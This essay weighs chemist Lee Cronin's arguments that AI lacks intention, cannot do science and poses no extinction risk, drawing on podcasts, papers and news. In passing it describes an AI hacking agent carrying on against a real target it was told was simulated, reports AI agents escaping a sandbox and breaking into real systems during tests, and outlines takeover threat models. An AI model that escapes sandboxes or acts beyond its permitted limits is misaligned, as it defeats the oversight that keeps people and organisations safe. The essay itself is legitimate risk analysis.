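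A goal people set can also lead to harm they did not intend. Suppose a company tests how well an AI agent can break into computer systems. The instructions describe the targets as simulated, but someone has mistakenly connected the agent to the internet. The agent comes across signs that its target is real, carries on, and breaks into another company's network.

Cronin could reasonably point out that people chose this task and made the mistake with the connection, so the break-in wouldn't be evidence that the agent had formed a purpose of its own. But he says that a model's intention comes from its prompter, and these testers never intended to attack a real organisation. The prompt alone wouldn't explain why the agent carried on when there were signs that the target was real. Cronin's position does allow for this kind of harm. He fully agreed with Fridman's warning that people have to think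 about the unintended consequences of giving capable systems control of things like a power grid.

### Whether AI can do science

In 2025 Cronin applied the argument about intention to his own profession, posting on Twitter that AI "cannot in principle" do science because it "is not autonomous" and "does not come up with its own problems to solve". In 2023 he had told Fridman that he calls AI "autonomous informatics", though he said this was just to make people grumpy.

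4gravitons' *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans*, a post on a physics blog, disputes the claim. The blogger admits to not knowing its context and accepts that current AI is probably bad at finding new problems, but takes "in principle" to imply something stronger, perhaps that AI is a tool and so can never be autonomous. The blogger answers that a flexible model is trivial to make autonomous in practice, using a second program that prompts the model for an action, carries it out, reports the result and prompts it for the next one.

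Someone might object that a human wrote that program for a human purpose. The blogger imagines a physicist who immerses a child in physics until the child becomes a physicist too, and asks whether the child is merely solving the parent's problem. Publicly funded scientists are in a similar position, since voters elect the representatives who fund the agencies, and the agencies pay for work on the problems they like. Anyone who thinks an outside purpose rules out autonomy has to conclude that these people don't do science either.

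The program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next step shows only that a model can keep acting, not that it will choose good problems. The example of the child is stronger because it concerns the principle. Cronin could reply that a child can give up physics for painting, whereas a model told to do physics will normally do physics. That is a real difference, but it concerns the freedom to leave science, and someone who never wanted to do anything else can still be a scientist.

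The biologist Johannes Jaeger, who wrote a critique of assembly theory, agrees with Cronin about the importance of choosing problems. Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* describes a discussion of judgement as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI. Judgement here means the ability to tell which problems are relevant. This ability may come from an organism's needs, which make some problems urgent and others irrelevant. Epoch AI found that models have trouble picking out the important results of their own research, which fits this view but doesn't show that the weakness is permanent.

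*Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report, describes a month-long project in Cronin's own field, chemistry, that paired AI with an automated laboratory developed by Google and the start-up Molecule.one. The AI helped to identify a promising area of chemistry, planned the experiments, ran them on the laboratory's equipment and analysed the results. Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, said that the company had designed the laboratory for AI models to use. The project would have failed without people, and "helped to identify" does not specify how much of the choice was theirs. Even so, the AI took some part in choosing the problem, which Cronin says AI cannot do.

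Hector Zenil, a leading critic of assembly theory, expects people's share of scientific work to keep shrinking. In King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), he predicts systems that will "actively do science without a scientist in the loop". This is still a forecast, since the chemistry project needed people.

### General intelligence and the 20-watt brain

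Cronin told Fridman that "we don't have any intelligence yet" and that AGI would not arrive anytime soon. He argued that nobody understands intelligence or how the brain produces it. He said that the only general intelligences in the universe are products of evolution. He added that the human brain is compact, belongs to a body and runs on 20 watts, while ChatGPT needs thousands of watts and people to correct it.

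Ignorance about intelligence is a weak argument for either side. If nobody understands intelligence, we can't be sure how far away AGI is. People can also produce things they don't understand. Boudry notes that breeders shaped dogs for millennia without knowing genetics, and developers train AI in a somewhat similar way, by keeping what performs well.

The point about evolution describes the past. Every chess player was a product of evolution too, until people built chess computers in the twentieth century. Cronin would answer that a chess computer is good at only one thing, and he made a similar point when he told Fridman that being "more capable" is different from being more intelligent. The disagreement is then about breadth, which researchers can test.

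The 20-watt figure, about half a kilowatt-hour a day, is impressive. It is relevant to how much machine intelligence would cost and how many copies a company could run, but it doesn't determine what a machine can do, just as a lorry can pull more than a horse despite the fuel it burns.

Cronin thinks human intelligence includes the ability to combine knowledge from every part of life at once to build explanations. He once called his nephew Bill "Billy", which the boy dislikes, and Bill replied by calling him "Leroy". Cronin was struck that Bill could do this without training. Fridman expected future language models to manage that kind of humour.

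Cronin contrasts this ability with induction, or expecting past patterns to continue. He borrows an example from the physicist David Deutsch, in which a chicken grows happier each time the farmer feeds it, until the day the farmer wrings its neck. According to Cronin, AI is in the chicken's position because it cannot build "universal explanations". That may describe many of AI's mistakes, but it doesn't fit the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which covers infinitely many sizes of grid, so no number of examples could have established the result.

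### Chem Machina

Cronin thinks AGI is possible. "We're going to get to AGI", he told Fridman, and the question is "when and what hardware". He doubts that today's hardware will be enough. The newsletter Natural 20 reports that by January 2026 he was calling superintelligent AGI a fantasy with no mechanism. He may have meant only machines far more capable than people, but the newsletter's summary doesn't make this clear.

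Cronin's interest in other hardware motivates Chem Machina, a project named after the film *Ex Machina*. He reasons that intelligence appeared after a long sequence that began with the origin of life and led to multicellular bodies, movement and senses. Creatures that could anticipate events, remember the past and imagine the future then had a great advantage. Because all of this happened in wet tissue, he wants to engineer a gel to use as reprogrammable hardware. He thinks it could process far more information, combine knowledge from different fields and train models "billions of times cheaper". At one billion times cheaper, a $100 million training run would cost ten cents. He offered no measurements to support the figure.

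He also said that Chem Machina would never be intelligent itself, because it would have no neurons or glial cells, which support neurons. This makes it an odd route to AGI. Cheaper training would help produce more of the kind of model he says isn't intelligent. His argument about intention would also apply to the gel, since someone would have to design and start it.

### Forecasts and measured progress

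The heads of leading AI companies expect AGI much sooner than Cronin did in 2023. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, forecast that it would arrive around 2030. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This test would put into practice Cronin's demand for something the past did not predict.

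Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. OpenAI says the AGI era has already begun, a claim that Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* questions. These companies have a commercial interest in such claims, as Cronin often points out, but they also see unreleased systems that outsiders cannot test. Each company may mean something different by AGI, so results on particular tasks are easier to interpret than these claims.

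METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take a skilled person. In 2025 it reported that the length of task agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Growth at that pace is hard to reconcile with Cronin's 2023 remark that he had seen no evidence of AGI coming soon. But most of the tasks involved software and had results a program could score, so the trend is weaker evidence about less clearly defined work. People also chose the tasks, so the measurements don't show how well the agents would choose their own problems.

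## Whether AI could cause human extinction

Cronin accepts that people can do a lot of harm with AI, but he puts the chance of "AGI doom" at 0%. In the 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argues that nobody can calculate P(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He says we can calculate the probability of an asteroid hitting Earth because it has happened before and we know the mechanism, which is gravity. AGI doom has no precedent and, he says, no mechanism. He compares it to the possibility that someone discovers anti-gravity. The atmosphere would then float away and we would all die, but he says nobody worries about that.

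Cronin has a point about the probability estimates. He recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, put the probability at 95%, and that Scott Aaronson put it at 2%. Two well-informed people would not give estimates almost fiftyfold apart if they were calculating them from the same data.

The comparison with anti-gravity is less convincing. Nobody has ever seen anti-gravity or knows how to start building it. General intelligence already exists in human brains, large companies are trying to build it in machines, and Cronin expects someone to succeed eventually. The comparison could at most apply to the next step, from AGI to extinction.

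### From unknown to zero

If nobody can calculate a probability, it is unknown, which is different from zero. Within about two minutes, Cronin said both that we don't know the probability and that it is zero.

Cronin's comments on the Boltzmann brain earlier in the interview suggest how he gets from one to the other. A Boltzmann brain is a hypothetical brain that forms by chance out of scattered matter if the universe lasts long enough. Cronin put the probability of this at zero too, because the idea leaves out the long evolution that a brain requires. He seems to think that nothing can happen without a history leading up to it. That is a reasonable objection to a brain that appears from nowhere, but AI systems have a history of development that engineers add to every month.

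Cronin has also been more cautious about calling things impossible. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, he said that whenever he calls something in science impossible, he wakes up the next day and decides he was wrong. He made an exception for travelling faster than light.

Cronin mocked Aaronson's 2% estimate by asking whether anyone would get into a lift that had a 2% chance of killing them. Presumably he meant that people who give such figures don't act as if they believe them. But the example also shows that an unlikely danger can still be worth avoiding.

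The philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests that figure as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. He concludes that the burden of proof falls mainly on people who want to dismiss the risk. Price was answering an editorial in *Nature*, not Cronin, but Cronin also dismisses the risk, putting it at 0%.

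The anti-gravity comparison is a fair reply to Price, because an imagined catastrophe doesn't deserve attention just because it would be terrible. There also has to be some reason to think it could happen. Price's main reason for AI is that many of the field's leading scientists are worried, though he acknowledges that other major figures disagree. No comparable group of physicists is worried about anti-gravity.

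### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Cronin compared doomers to people who discover fire and conclude that the planet will one day burn at random. In the 1940s, physicists building the first atomic bomb assessed a very similar risk, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere, even though it had no precedent.

The physicists were afraid that a bomb would heat the surrounding air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread to the next layer of air and then around the world. But hot electrons radiate energy, and air is so transparent that most of this energy escapes. The physicists therefore compared the rates of energy gain and loss at different temperatures. When they didn't know a value, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, they assumed the most dangerous plausible one.

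In the calculations of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, energy losses always exceeded energy gains. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, three Manhattan Project scientists summarised the calculations in a 1946 report. One of them, Emil Konopinski, had shown before the first test in July 1945 that ignition could not happen. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Enrico Fermi jokingly taking bets on ignition hours before the explosion.

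In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) finds the analysis convincing but notes that it gives no probability. Konopinski and his colleagues mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and they recommended further work. The famous figure of just under three in a million came from Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. According to the writer Pearl Buck, he said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent can't see how anyone could have calculated it. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too high.

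This supports Cronin's suspicion of precise figures, but it also shows that a risk can be assessed without a precedent. The physicists could nearly rule out ignition because they understood how nuclei gain energy and how hot gas loses it. Cronin has no similar calculation for AI, and he says nobody understands intelligence. If he is right, that is a reason to be less confident that a more intelligent system would be harmless.

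Even a good calculation can leave something out. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, largely because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

Physicists have sometimes used evidence from natural events instead. Before a collider at Brookhaven in New York started smashing gold nuclei together in 2000, some people worried that it might create a kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, so one team used the observed rate of exploding stars to put the chance of disaster below one in 50 million. Kent objects that this sounds safer than it is, because with a world population of six billion it still allows for an average of 120 deaths.

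The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do something like Compton's calculation. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a 2025 news report, says that he and three students propose a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Nobody can look up the inputs to such a calculation the way they can look up a nuclear reaction rate, so Tegmark's 90% and Cronin's 0% both deserve some of the suspicion that Kent directs at the figure of three in a million.

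### Fridman's two rebuttals

Fridman pointed to nature, where species differ in intelligence and humans have used their extra intelligence to dominate the others. He said that if people built something ten times smarter than themselves, they couldn't predict what it would do, especially if they had put it in charge of power grids or weapons.

Cronin said Fridman's comparison failed "100%". He repeated that AI has no intentions of its own, and saw no reason to expect people to build anything more intelligent than themselves. But humans have wiped out many species without intending to, often by clearing land for something else. A better objection is that "ten times smarter" has no agreed meaning, and that every species in the comparison evolved to compete for food and territory, whereas AI systems did not.

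Fridman argued in his second rebuttal that a system could do damage if it were capable in a few specific ways and people gave it enough control, even if it weren't smarter than people in general. Cronin agreed, and later gave his own example of an unintended consequence, saying that cleaning sulphur out of the air had accelerated global warming.

Cronin then said he would "really like an AI to be in charge of all world politics", and imagined game theorists working out the smallest number of nuclear weapons to distribute around the world so that nobody would start a war. He was plainly improvising, and warned that the idea would sound ridiculous, but it is still an example of giving AI the control that worried Fridman.

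Fridman and Cronin disagreed less than their language suggests. Fridman said he pictured a mistake causing something like 5% of the world to suffer deeply, not the end of civilisation. Five percent would be about 400 million people. Cronin replied that he understood.

### The demand for a mechanism

Cronin complains that when he asks doomers for a mechanism, "they just make something up". Liron Shapira (2026), who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, does give an outline. He argues that godlike AI is coming soon, that people will fail to align the first such systems with human interests, and that even aligned ones would lead to a lethal equilibrium. Cronin mostly argues against the first claim, but doubting it doesn't reduce the risk of extinction to zero. Someone who gives such AI a 10% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, is still left with a 1% risk.

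This argument is an outline and does not give a mechanism comparable to gravity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains why the details are hard to supply. In the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*, he says that humanity is dangerous, but not "because somebody else gave us guns". People worked out how to make weapons themselves, and Soares expects a superintelligence to be better than the best humans at every mental task, including finding ways to get what it wants. This reasonably explains why the details are missing, but it also makes the claim hard to test.

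The early part of the story now has some precedent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Claude models have also broken into real systems during tests. These break-ins show that AI can act outside the limits people set for it, but they are little evidence of how likely extinction is. Astronomers can learn about large asteroids partly from small ones because they know roughly how the number of asteroids falls as size increases, but nobody knows anything similar about AI accidents.

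Cronin debated Shapira in October 2024. According to the Doom Debates outline, they spent about two and a half minutes on P(doom) and nearly ten on the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from 2023 in which many AI scientists and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They spent another six and a half minutes comparing a rescue robot's intent with a clock's. That comparison bears on extinction risk because a system that works around obstacles is harder to stop, since the obstacles could include the people trying to stop it.

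### Paperclips, viruses and nanobots

Cronin also disputes specific doomsday scenarios. In the best known, someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it uses up everything, including people. Cronin tells his listeners to "do the math" and says there isn't enough energy or material for this.

The maths supports Cronin if the paperclip story means turning the whole planet into paperclips. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity would take as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches it in about 40 million years. But long before that, a system could ruin the farmland, fresh water and fairly stable climate that people depend on, while leaving nearly all of the planet's iron in the ground. The story was only meant to show that a harmless-sounding goal can have terrible results, and any goal that needs a lot of resources would illustrate this equally well.

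His second example is a virus that kills everyone. Cronin said that extremely deadly viruses had appeared before but burned out because they killed their hosts too quickly to spread. Fridman asked whether someone could engineer a virus that killed only humans. Cronin had just called the idea of a perfect virus nonsensical, but he allowed that a bad actor could make "something bad". He added that "we would see it coming" and could do something about it.

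Viruses tend to burn out partly because of natural selection, but this isn't guaranteed, and someone who wanted to do harm wouldn't be limited to what selection favours. Noticing an outbreak early doesn't always contain it either. Doctors noticed COVID-19 early, and it still spread around the world. It is reasonable to doubt that any virus could kill everyone, but that doubt depends partly on how well people would respond.

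This example also blurs the line Cronin draws between doom and misuse. In 2025 scientists used an AI model to design new viruses that infect bacteria, and many of them worked. These viruses pose no threat to people, but they show that people can now design new viruses without waiting for them to evolve. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He says many people find a rogue AI implausible and wrongly conclude that there is no existential risk. Cronin accepts that bad people will use AI to do bad things, so he also needs a reason to think those things will never be catastrophic.

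The third example is the nanobot. Eric Drexler imagined machines built with atomic precision that could copy themselves, and some people feared they would get out of control. Cronin says such machines are impossible because they would lack resources and nobody could build them precisely enough. He adds that the only working molecular technology we know of came from evolution.

This is the strongest of Cronin's three cases, and here he is speaking as a chemist. But bacteria are tiny machines that copy themselves, so his objection is to Drexler's rigid cogs, not to self-replication in general. Cronin has become more optimistic about molecular machines. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 312*, recorded in 2025, he says that some are already within reach and that his group has used a chemputer to make one, though he doesn't suggest that it can copy itself. Even if Drexler's nanobots are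 impossible, that rules out one possible weapon and has little bearing on the others.

### The dangers Cronin accepts

Cronin told Fridman in 2023 that he wanted to go on record as being really worried about fake data and fake users. "I want authentic people, authentic data," he said. He also wants people to be careful about using AI to manipulate others. He seems to have kept this view. Geeky Gadgets, summarising his January 2026 interview with the YouTuber Wes Roth, reports that he still dismissed predictions of an AI apocalypse as speculative and said the real risks lay in misuse, including misinformation, political manipulation and the reinforcement of social biases. He was equally scornful of promises that AI will bring infinite abundance.

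Cronin's worries about fake users and manipulation are connected, because a crowd of fake users who all seem to agree might sway someone more than a single chatbot could. Manipulation is also relevant to the mechanism he says is missing, because a system without a body could still get things done if it could persuade people to do them.

Cronin's own laboratory gives software another way to affect the physical world. One of his models designs molecules, and a chemputer can then try to make them. He discussed chemputer safety in his 2022 interview with Fridman and related precautions on The Jim Rutt Show. Chemify keeps its robots in its own facilities partly for safety and security, and Cronin doesn't think people should generally own such machines outside research. He wants chemistry code to meet a formal standard, like the software that flies airliners, because a mistake could start a fire.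 He is particularly wary of letting ChatGPT write that code, since chatbots make things up.

These precautions are sensible and mainly guard against accidents. Restricting who can use the machines should also help against deliberate misuse, but restricting access may get harder as the company grows, and Cronin hopes to build its chemical factories all over the world.

### Regulation and motives

Cronin told Fridman that "the whole regulation of AI is nonsensical" and asked why anyone would regulate Excel. He also endorsed a remark by AI researcher Yann LeCun about people trying to regulate jet engines before anyone had invented them. A few minutes after the Excel comment, he said he was "happy to be regulated" to make sure the systems he creates, including computer systems, don't help people do bad things.

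The two positions are consistent if he opposes rules for AI as a general technology but accepts rules for dangerous uses of it, much as governments regulate banks but not the spreadsheets they use. But if a general-purpose AI system, unlike a spreadsheet, can look for a way into someone else's computer while carrying out an ordinary task, rules about its use may come too late, and there is a case for testing the system before its release.

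Cronin also said he would love AI researchers to learn from the people who deal with chemical and biological weapons, who agree that some things are bad and nobody should do them. International treaties ban both kinds of weapon, and inspectors visit factories under the chemical weapons treaty. The example suits Cronin as a chemist, since he is willing to have his own machines regulated, but it is an odd choice given that he calls AI regulation nonsensical.

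Cronin's main fear is that people will use talk of doom to control regulation and stop others from generating knowledge. To explain such talk, he suggested that a new religion may be emerging, that Yudkowsky enjoys predicting disaster, and that big companies want the public to be impressed by AI's power. His "pet theory" is that technology companies are drawing attention to AI doom to cover up the harm that social media has done to teenagers. He offered no evidence for these explanations, and he said he didn't think the doomers were being malicious.

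Some of these theories may be true of some people, but they don't easily explain why Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, publicly warned in 2026 that AI could end humanity. Fortune reports that Anthropic's head of alignment quickly agreed. Cronin might call that marketing, but Price argues that attacks on the motives of people who give warnings are mostly noise unless they affect the warning's credibility. Cronin himself has a commercial interest in light regulation because he runs a company that sells automated chemistry, but that is no reason to reject his argument about asteroids.
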